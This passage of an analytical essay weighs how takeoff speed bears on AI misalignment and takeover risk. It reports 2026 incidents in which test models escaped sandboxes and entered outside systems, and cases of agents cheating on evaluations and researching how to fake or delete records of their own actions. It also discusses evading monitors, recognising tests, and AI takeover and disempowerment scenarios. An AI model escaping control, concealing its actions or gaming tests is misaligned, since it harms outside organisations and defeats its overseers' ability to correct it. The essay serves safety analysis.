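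AI companies are the clearest case. A model that does AI research needs to read and change the company's code, run experiments on its chips, and help judge the results. With the same permissions, a misaligned model could weaken the software that monitors it, send a copy of itself elsewhere, or tamper with the training of its successor. An AI company tends to reverse the order that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It gives some of its most sensitive work to its newest model, which people know least about, because a better model is most useful for that work.

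A misaligned model that tampers with its successor could also cause harm long afterwards. Suppose it corrupts the successor's training in 2027, and hospitals and ministries cautiously adopt the successor's descendants over the following fifteen years. Their caution would help only if their trials exposed the fault. The best time to prevent the harm would have been before the first model started work, when it had no customers.

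At present, the main protection against catastrophe through misalignment seems to be that models aren't capable enough to cause it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of such a catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. This protection disappears as models improve, whereas good restrictions on access might last for a few generations of models. The review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

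### A system that has never left the data centre

In his interview with Patel, Christiano described how a developer might produce an overwhelmingly powerful system without releasing it. Automated AI research could lead within about a year to systems much better than people at almost everything. The developer would need no outside customers, except perhaps to pay for the chips. He thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people little chance of competing with or controlling it.

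One objection is that such a system would know the world only from text and practice exercises. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) calls this problem the "sim-to-real gap", a term from robotics. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk using years' worth of simulated practice, completed in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. But for many other tasks, skills learned in simulation transfer poorly. Lee thinks similar gaps help explain why AI is transforming programming and mathematics but not law, architecture or sales, and he doesn't expect massive disruption in other professions by 2028.

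Christiano answers that superintelligence will be good at learning from real-world experience. If so, it wouldn't need to know everything about the world by the end of training, because it could learn the rest afterward. The dispute is then about how much experience it would need and whether it could get it before anyone stopped it. Nobody can measure this for a system that doesn't exist, and today's models are a poor guide if automated researchers make AI learn more efficiently, as Kokotajlo expects.

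The gap also protects people better in some areas than in others. A system that had practised only in simulation might fail badly with a real power grid or in negotiations with a hostile government. But the programs a model works on inside a data centre are much like those outside, so an unreleased system would probably be most dangerous, at first, to other people's computers.

Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go at full speed. If a takeover requires superintelligence, to which he gave a one-in-three chance, his estimates imply a more than 30% chance of takeover if developers reach superintelligence at full speed. These are personal judgements, but even a tenth of his 10% estimate would be a 1% annual risk of losing control of the world.

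The outline of Christiano's argument predates recent news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano's view changed partly because of METR's findings on Anthropic and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself.

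A developer may keep a dangerous model private for safety reasons, but someone less careful might steal it and use it. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share his view.

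### What models did in tests in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 gave the first good evidence of what unreleased models might do to outside systems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of AI agents took part, trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

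The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January, but the company found it only in August. In all four cases, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet.

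The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

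Nobody knowingly granted the access that mattered in these cases. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier, Anthropic's were connected by accident, and Mythos 5 used its connection for things the British testers had not approved. Organisations that rely on extending access slowly as a safeguard have to guard against all three possibilities.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the company's security and its models. It identified two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the four cases it assessed in September, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

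These models behaved badly in the real world while treating it as a test, which is nearly the reverse of the usual worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. Either way, an organisation that relies on trial runs can't assume that a model will act the same outside them.

The incidents should be interpreted with caution. The testers asked models to break into computer systems and had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. The models also seem to have been pursuing their assigned tasks or a better score, rather than power for its own sake. Nine runs in 43 is a high rate, but serious cases seem to be very rare outside this kind of test. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. It picked out 9.2 million for closer review and found no other case as serious as the four it already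 knew about. However, Claude did that review, so the result depends partly on how well Claude recognises misbehaviour by other copies of itself.

The incidents did change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds on some points. In September they conceded that their original essay had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in one area, such as cybersecurity, while remaining mediocre in others. These concessions are substantial because the original essay argued that almost all the danger came from deployment.

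Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents are primarily about security. They say that known methods of control, meaning limits on what an agent can do regardless of its aims, would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They think further spending on control is likely to achieve more than further spending on alignment, but warn that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. They also note that the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks.

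Better security would probably have been the quickest fix for models of this ability. Control is harder to rely on for a system that does most of a company's research, because the system needs wide access to be useful and every restriction slows the work. Such a system might also help build the controls. At that point, the company would want some reason to trust the system's aims as well as the controls.

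### Whether the explosion is the right thing to argue about

Christiano's argument is about an intelligence explosion, but the test incidents happened without one. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, and whether developers should slow down to prevent that. He has become increasingly sceptical that this is the argument people should be having.

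Smith's summary of the dispute over the returns to AI research suggests that economists might take years to settle it, which would delay any safety policy that depended on the answer. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Smith offers METR's report on Anthropic as a counterpoint, but cautions that it relies on private data.

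The incidents support Smith's doubt about the frame. To judge whether an unreleased model could do harm, people need to know what it can do, what it can reach and whether it does what its developer intends. They can investigate this without agreeing on how likely an intelligence explosion is. But an explosion would affect how far the developer's best system could get ahead of everyone else's. Outside defenders will have tools nearly as good if the lead is a few months, but they would be almost helpless if it were equivalent to ten years of progress. A forecaster who thinks an explosion is likely therefore has reason to worry much more about internal deployment.

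### Which harms depend on adoption

Some harms do require AI to be in wide use, while others need only a single system or a single person:

| What the harm requires | Examples | Effect of slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Wide adoption | Mass job losses; greater inequality; data loss caused by an agent that runs most consumer devices | Delays the harm and gives people time to respond |
| One well-placed system | Sabotage of a successor's training; escape from the developer; break-ins to outside computers | Little protection, if the developer gives the system access |
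| A malicious user | Fraud; cyberattacks; help with making a biological weapon | Little protection once the user has the model, and possibly a disadvantage |

Slow adoption can therefore reduce *p*, the chance that alignment decides the outcome, without bringing it near zero. Suppose somebody puts *p* at 20%, with 12 percentage points from systems in wide use and 8 from a system that only its developer uses. Even if slow adoption removed the first risk, *p* would be 8%. Alignment work would be worth 40% as much as before, and it would have to be ready by the time the developer first relied on the system.

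Alignment helps least against malicious users. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a user who asks a model for a persuasive email. The model has no information about whether the user will send it as marketing or use it to trick an employee into revealing a password. They would therefore put most of the defences at the point of attack, such as email filters, better protection for important computer systems, and screening of orders for materials that could be used in biological weapons. They expect the same defences to help against misaligned AI.

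But in cybersecurity, at least, slow adoption adds to the danger, because organisations have to adopt those defences too and attackers don't have to wait until they do. A hospital or water company that takes ten years to adopt AI may be nearly as slow to adopt AI-based security. Kapoor and Narayanan now think it plausible that better agents will tip the balance towards attackers, and they call for urgent action to help defenders.

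## How control could be lost gradually as AI spreads

Some researchers think the spread of AI into every office, court and newsroom could itself lead to catastrophe, even if it takes forty years and no system ever escapes from its developer. People would hand over one task after another, each time for a good reason, and discover too late that their influence had come from doing those tasks.

### Getting what can be measured

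*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people could lose control if developers fail to align AI. The first arises because trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good.

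Machine learning widens this gap because it lets organisations search through far more strategies than people could try. Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safer. At first the AI does this by preventing crime. Later it finds that hiding failures and discouraging complaints also improve the figures. Similarly, a company's AI might learn to raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators.

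For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the systems grow more complex, this becomes too hard for people to work out unaided, and they hand the job to AI that pursues some measurable target of its own. Christiano thinks there may never be a time when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer. He expects popular movements for reform but thinks they would be poorly aimed, and he thinks a country that stopped using such systems would fall behind economically and militarily.

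### Influence-seeking and correlated failure

Christiano's second story concerns systems that seek influence. Training tries a huge number of ways for a system to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own purposes would also score well, because performing well would get it more influence.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals would match what its developers intend. But training changes a system in small steps, so the system might settle on roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from this strategy.

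AI systems that seek influence would at first be useful and look harmless. If organisations gave more responsibility to systems that looked harmless, they would be rewarding them for looking harmless, whether or not they were. Overseers can catch a system that seeks influence only if they understand something it doesn't. Once people no longer understand anything the systems don't, they have to automate the oversight, and the automated overseers might seek influence too.

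As society comes to depend on these systems, the danger grows until society could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together. Christiano expects such a failure to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave, the disruption pushes others further from the conditions they were trained for, and frightened people make the disruption worse. People rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but here they would face capable systems they could not remove. In a quieter version, an automated army does not respond to a general's order.

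The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a comment that these stories involve robot armies too, although some readers took them to be free of violence. He reasoned that if the only armies that matter are automated, people who lose control of AI face a military force they can't defeat.

Both stories assume that AI is in fairly broad use. Christiano thought that if takeoff were fast enough, much the same problems would arise inside an AI laboratory instead.

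### Three ties that depend on people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated attempt by AI to seize power. People influence their societies partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the economy, culture and the state can't function without them.

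Firms need workers and have to pay them. Workers spend their wages, so firms produce what workers want. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep their staff lose customers to firms that don't. Wages then shrink, and people have less influence over what the economy produces. Competition also puts pressure on managers to let AI make their decisions.

Culture has depended on people because ideas could survive only in human minds. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. AI can write, recommend and respond to stories and arguments without human help, so ideas that harm people could keep spreading.

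States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs enough of them to cooperate. When machines can collect revenue, run government offices and guard the palace, a government loses much less if its people refuse.

Each loss can lead to others. The owners of AI-run firms can pay for lobbying and persuasive content. Voters who hear every day that human judgement is slow and biased may accept laws that remove it, and those laws let AI take over more of the economy. Repairing only one of the three ties would be hard because the loss of the other two would tend to weaken it again.

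### A state that stops needing its workers

The clearest example is a government's income. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled how automation affects public finances in the European Union. Leaving out other taxes, their equation for revenue as a share of value added (roughly, national income) is:

revenue = τ_L × *s*_L + τ_K × (1 − *s*_L) + τ_C × (1 − *s*_E)

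Here *s*_L is labour's share of income and *s*_E is the share of spending that goes to public services. The tax rates are 37% on labour (τ_L), 19.6% on capital (τ_K) and 19.6% on private consumption (τ_C). In 2023, *s*_L was 51.9% and *s*_E was 18.3%. Taxes on labour therefore bring in 19.2% of value added, taxes on capital 9.4% and taxes on consumption 16%, for a total of 44.6%.

Suppose AI-run firms replace most workers and labour's share falls to 10%, a far larger change than any that Bastani and colleagues simulate. If nothing else in the equation changes, labour taxes bring in 3.7%, capital taxes 17.6% and consumption taxes still 16%, for a total of about 37%. The economy would need to be only 20% larger for the government to raise as much revenue as before. But labour taxes would supply a tenth of it instead of 43%, and capital taxes nearly half.

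That changes what a government loses by neglecting its people, even if every AI obeys its owner. When the economy depended on human workers, poor schools and hospitals eventually lowered tax receipts, and a general strike could force ministers to negotiate within days. Once AI does most of the work, schools are an expense with little return, and a strike stops almost nothing. If a handful of AI-run firms pay most of the capital taxes, the finance minister has to worry about what those firms want, such as cheap electricity, land for data centres and fewer rules that require a human signature. Citizens still vote, but more of them live on benefits, which the government could cut without hurting its own income.

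Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend consumption taxes as the main source of revenue once labour income has shrunk. A government that relies on these taxes still gains when people have money to spend, but not if that money comes from state benefits, because the tax then returns only part of what the government has paid out. Korinek and Lockwood also describe a later stage in which AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for purposes that involve no human consumption, so that consumption taxes fail too.

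The think tank ITIF (2026) argues that AI will not destroy the tax base. It calculates that labour's share of American income would have to drop from 57% to roughly 52% in a single year for federal tax revenue to fall below the previous year's, and that growth would restore the revenue a year later. Over the past 73 years, labour's share has fallen by an average of 0.1% a year. This is a good reply to anyone who expects governments to run out of money soon, but it doesn't address the worry about disempowerment, which is that governments could remain well funded while relying on fewer people for their revenue.

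The government's budget may still worsen somewhat. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but the deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of value added, because income moves from heavily taxed labour to lightly taxed capital while demand for public services rises with output. If the government holds services at their old level, the deficit falls by 1.5 points instead.

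Countries that import their AI could be worse off. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which uses the United Kingdom as its example, points out that when an AI agent replaces a worker, the value becomes profit that may belong to a company abroad. In Bastani and colleagues' version with foreign owners, the deficit can rise even if public services don't grow. Such a country would lose part of its tax base as well as its need for workers.

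Oil states give some idea of the political effects. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. The comparison works better for power than for income, since Saudi and Omani citizens have little say over how much their rulers give them. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has kept both its democracy and its welfare state. So the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal. The paper recommends taxing AI use soon, while governments still have reasons to share the proceeds.

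### Whether it is an alignment problem if AI obeys

Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff speeds, makes the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. He argues that although wages may vanish, humans will by default own the machines and can have their AI invest for them. If AI systems somehow earn their own income, governments can tax it at more than 50%. He also expects that people with money will still decide which culture gets an audience.

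Above all, Davidson can't see how the people at the top would lose control. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If alignment works, each of them can have a truthful, superhumanly capable adviser who would warn them if they were heading for ruin, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

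Kulveit replied that the answer depends on whom the AI obeys. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution, in which case officials would increasingly just approve what it proposes. Or it might serve one person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. He doesn't think the people formally in charge of large institutions control them even now. For example, Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in setting or spending them.

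Another commenter pointed out that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and that later British kings gave up power knowing this. The history therefore looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than a gradual drift. Davidson also asked why officials wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals, or why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

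David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, said leaders might also fail by knowingly accepting a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases. Each person who accepts makes it harder for others to refuse, because the others have to stay competitive in the meantime. Krueger also expects safe systems to perform much worse than unsafe ones, so competition could stop people from using an alignment solution they already have.

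Davidson seems to have the better argument about presidents and chief executives, who would have strong reasons to keep control and good advice on how to keep it. His argument applies much less to everyone else. The state in the example has no alignment problem, yet most of its citizens have lost their power. Technical alignment can't prevent that, but it would determine whether anyone was left who could reverse it.

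Davidson also tried to make the best case he could for the opposing view. In his version, about twenty leading AI companies compete to sell systems that don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use these systems, even though they give users less than 1% of the value and divert the rest to worthless ends. People adopt beliefs that justify this, and companies stop offering AI that contradicts those beliefs. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a large change was unlikely.

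### Property and votes

People without wages would depend heavily on property rights, which Kulveit points out exist only because states enforce them. David Duvenaud, another co-author, adds that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. When he wrote, most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so they could not own a little of everything. A reply to him noted that such rules on buying shares restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules would therefore shift wealth towards well-connected investors, which would again concentrate power rather than disempower everyone.

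A made-up example shows how slowly ownership could shift. Suppose people own 99% of all capital, AI-run firms that answer to nobody own the other 1%, and both earn 10% a year. People spend some of their earnings, so their capital grows by 7% a year, while the firms reinvest everything and grow by 10%. The firms own about 4% of all capital after 50 years and half after 166 years. If the firms earn 20% a year instead, they own half after 40 years.

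A tax could stop the slower version. Korinek and Lockwood treat AI-controlled capital as something people can harvest, like a forest, and ask how much to take now and how much to leave to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. The firms' capital would then grow by about 6% a year, more slowly than people's. The tax would not be enough if the firms earned 20%, and in either case a government would have to be willing and able to collect it.

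It is also unclear why anyone would let firms like these exist. Davidson notes that an owner can compete just as well by letting an AI make money for her unsupervised. Competition pushes her to stop supervising the AI, but not to give up her legal right to the profits. After decades without supervision, though, she might no longer be able to exercise that right.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the decline worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, new political coalitions or a change in how people understand their situation. People have often organised against a technology or taken control of it.

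The American votes against data centres in November 2026 support Jedlička, but those voters were objecting to local problems that people notice quickly. They may be slower to object to losing bargaining power that they seldom use. Jedlička also expects that fear or hope of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives, so if he is right, a smooth decline is less likely but a good outcome is no more likely.

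### Early measurements

The nearest thing to direct evidence is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over decisions that depended on their values. In some conversations, people asked what to say to a partner and apparently sent the AI's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

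Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated those conversations higher than average. Even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred a disempowering answer. Christiano predicts this pattern in his first story, because developers can easily measure users' approval, which is not the same as users being better off.

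The study mostly measures the potential for harm in single conversations, and the rise may reflect a change in who leaves ratings, so it doesn't show that societies are losing control. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, two of its four authors, also worked on the disempowerment paper. They link the two papers by suggesting that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, important work will reflect human values less and less.

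People could also lose skills. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding that doctors who had used AI for twelve weeks to look for growths in the bowel found 21% fewer growths when the AI was taken away. In the paper's mathematical model, people keep their abilities until AI passes a threshold, then lose them abruptly, and recovery takes longer than institutions usually plan for. Doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of the skill in the model, and occasional AI failures help because they force people to practise. The threshold comes from the model's equations and has not been observed in a society. But if it is roughly right, decades of slow adoption could pass with few signs of trouble before a sudden decline.

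### Using the extra time

Davidson thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people could study a gradual process as it unfolds, with powerful AI to help them, whereas a takeover might leave no chance to respond. Slow spread could also help with alignment. If companies have very capable, decently aligned AI years before most of the economy uses it, millions of copies could spend those years improving alignment. The somewhat misaligned systems that gradual disempowerment would require might then never come into wide use. This depends on the first systems being honest enough to do the work properly.

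The case for waiting is weaker for institutions. People would understand the problem better in twenty years, but they might have less power to act on it. Workers are in a good position to demand a share in the ownership of AI while they can still strike and their taxes still fund the government. Korinek and Lockwood list sovereign wealth funds and wide ownership of AI companies among the measures to take before labour loses its value. Davidson suggests that governments could use taxes on AI to give everyone capital, and require people to keep it invested and live on the returns. People would then depend less on each year's budget, though they would still need courts to protect their investments.

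The technical work would differ somewhat from preventing a sudden takeover. Developers would need to train AI on something better than users' immediate approval, so that it tells people even what they don't want to hear. Ordinary citizens would need AI advisers that are as truthful as those of governments and large firms, and nearly as capable. Someone would also have to decide whose orders an automated police force or army must refuse, because its obedience to the government is part of the danger.

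A slower spread makes it easier to keep control of AI only if people watch for the right signs. Incomes, tax receipts and satisfaction with AI could all rise while people lose control. Better warning signs would be a falling share of tax revenue from wages, public decisions that no official can explain or overturn, and hospitals or ministries that can't operate for a week without AI. Governments could start tracking all three now, while the trends are still easy to reverse.

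## Whether a slow takeoff lets people find and fix alignment failures

Warning signs help only if people act on them in time. Robin Hanson's case for waiting assumes that weak systems will cause visible trouble and that people will fix it before strong systems arrive. Many technologies became safe this way. In the 1950s, metal fatigue destroyed two of the first jet airliners in flight. Investigators found the cause, and engineers designed later aircraft to resist it. A gradual takeoff would allow many rounds of such learning, while a sudden one might allow none.

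### The case for trial and error

Weak AI systems already show many of the faults that worry people about strong ones. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, for example by deleting files or going beyond their instructions. An AI classifier judged that about 79% described no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% (121 reports) described severe or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures. Still, thousands of users are finding faults while most of them do little or no lasting damage.

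Developers have commercial reasons to respond to alignment failures, since customers won't keep paying for an agent that wrecks their work. A gradual takeoff also lets each generation of AI help check the next. When Anthropic searched its records for break-ins like those of the summer, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, which would have taken one person about 770 years of full-time work at ten minutes each.

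### Who does the research

The speed of takeoff also affects who works on alignment, a point alignment researchers have debated since 2022. If takeoff is sudden, the danger of an AI takeover will never look much more obvious than it does today, so the people who already worry about it will have to do most of the research. Their job is only to solve the technical problem.

If takeoff is gradual, much of the alignment problem appears first in commercial products, and large companies assign their own engineers to it. Specialists who worry about catastrophe are then in effect collaborating with a much larger group of future engineers, who will have better models to study but may be less cautious. The specialists do the most good by predicting which faults those engineers will neglect.

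Alignment researchers proposed using AI to help people judge another AI's answers, or having two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Developers would probably have tried simple versions of both without these proposals, because they need to check answers anyway. Alignment specialists contribute by working out where these methods fail and what to do in those cases.

So a slow takeoff can lower *d* (the difference a piece of work makes) for research on faults that customers notice, but leave it high for other research. It is uncertain how much of the alignment problem industry will solve. A company might make a self-driving car behave well with a thousand small patches, such as training it to pay more attention to street signs, but none of those patches would help anyone align a system that runs a laboratory.

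### Repairs that hide the fault

Companies mostly fix the problems their customers can see. Suppose a social network ranks posts by clicks and users complain about the rubbish that results. The company changes the ranking and the complaints stop. If the new feed also shows people only opinions they agree with, most users will like it, and the company will have less reason to change it.

In a made-up example, a system has 100 faults, and tests can reveal 90 of them. Each round of testing and repair removes half of the remaining faults that tests can reveal. After five rounds, about 3 of these are left, along with the 10 that tests can't reveal, and further rounds won't remove those 10. If one repair in ten only teaches the system to conceal a fault, the number of hidden faults eventually rises to 19. The system then passes nearly every test, and more time for the same testing won't remove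 the hidden faults.

Training can produce this kind of concealment without anyone intending it. If a developer penalises a model whenever it catches the model cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating in ways the developer misses. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an example of the second from the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had solved their task in the intended way, so they researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. They got some of these techniques to work in trials.

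Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If developers reward reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what it then does. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists grading pressure on models' reasoning among the training errors that Anthropic disclosed in August.

Developers can guard against concealment by keeping some of their detection methods out of training. Suppose they train a model against one monitor and use a second only to measure. If the first then detects less cheating but the second doesn't, the model has learned to evade the first monitor. This is a good answer to the objection as long as developers don't train against the second monitor, even when it still detects cheating. They also need new methods as models learn about the old ones, and a slow takeoff would give them more time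 to invent some.

Rejecting bad work may not stop cheating from spreading among agents that work in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

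The habit also carried over to new work. Agents were given a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A company could delete cheats from the record, which would probably work better than labelling them. But a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when there was nothing to copy.

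### Systems that recognise a test

People learn little from testing if a misaligned system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously misaligned, and an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model would pass only one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If it would recognise the test and pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. Repeating the same kind of test wouldn't help much, because a model that recognised it once would probably do so again.

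Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, acknowledging that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

Present models often misbehave in tests anyway. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating tried it. The tasks required models to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network, and cheating meant leaving the scope of the task or breaking its rules. One task was impossible because of a setup mistake, and the model attempting it kept trying to cheat. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert.

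Awareness of tests doesn't stop today's models from showing failures, which is reassuring about the tests. It is less reassuring about later models, because people are learning mostly from the failures of systems that conceal little. Asking the models about their cheating afterwards didn't help much, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

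Developers can check their tests by comparing how a model behaves in them with how it behaves in real use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The comparison gets more useful the longer a model has been in use, so it works best when developers leave plenty of time between generations. It can't show how a model would behave with opportunities that no user has yet given it.

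### Many small steps

Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. CERN's physicists likewise reviewed the dangers of their collider before switching it on. Both groups had a clear deadline for these checks, but a gradual takeoff may never provide one. Each release looks acceptable because the new model is only a little more capable than the last one, which caused no catastrophe. Stopping will also be harder once society has come to rely on AI.

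But small steps could also reduce the danger. Suppose going from today's AI to superintelligence in one leap carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and developers instead take ten equal steps. If a step a tenth as large carries a tenth of the risk, or 2%, the total risk is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, which is hardly better than the leap. If the risk instead falls with the square of the step's size, each step carries a 0.2% risk and the total is about 2%.

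The second assumption is reasonable if engineers understand the current system well enough to predict how a slightly different one will behave. It is much less reasonable if they move on to the next system before studying the current one.

A developer can set itself a decision point by promising in advance to stop at a certain level of danger, but it can also withdraw the promise. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, complains that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that risks were under control. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Companies do learn things that justify changing their rules, but a promise that a company can revise under competitive pressure will do little to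 stop a series of small steps.

### A threshold that gradual change can cross

People can learn this way only if they survive their mistakes and remain able to correct them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It that gradual progress doesn't guarantee this. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual by human standards but fast by evolutionary ones. The change from pre-industrial to industrial civilisation was faster still. Neither was slow enough for other animals to adapt meaningfully.

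A small improvement in an AI system can have large consequences when the outcome depends on a contest, such as the system trying to escape from its developer. People can learn from the failed attempt of a system that is slightly too weak, but a slightly stronger one would escape, and there may be no second attempt to study. If both systems are misaligned and good at judging their chances, people also can't learn much about the stronger one from the weaker one's behaviour. The weaker system does best by cooperating, because resistance would fail and lead to its correction.

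In its report on the safety of its summer models, Anthropic cited its experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely in the new ones. The argument above calls this kind of inference into question, and Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

The comparison with animals, however, leaves out the help people would have. Chimpanzees had no allies almost as clever as humans, but in a gradual takeoff, people facing a misaligned system would have the previous generation of AI and rival developers' systems on their side. The point of no return would depend on how far the misaligned system was ahead of everything opposing it, so better defences would delay it. Early systems might also misjudge their chances and make clumsy attempts that serve as warnings.

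This seems a good reason to expect a higher threshold in a gradual takeoff, but not to expect no threshold at all. The argument depends on the older systems being aligned. If developers train successive models on similar data with similar methods, the models may share a fault. Vaid's experiments suggest that misbehaviour can also spread between agents that work together. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

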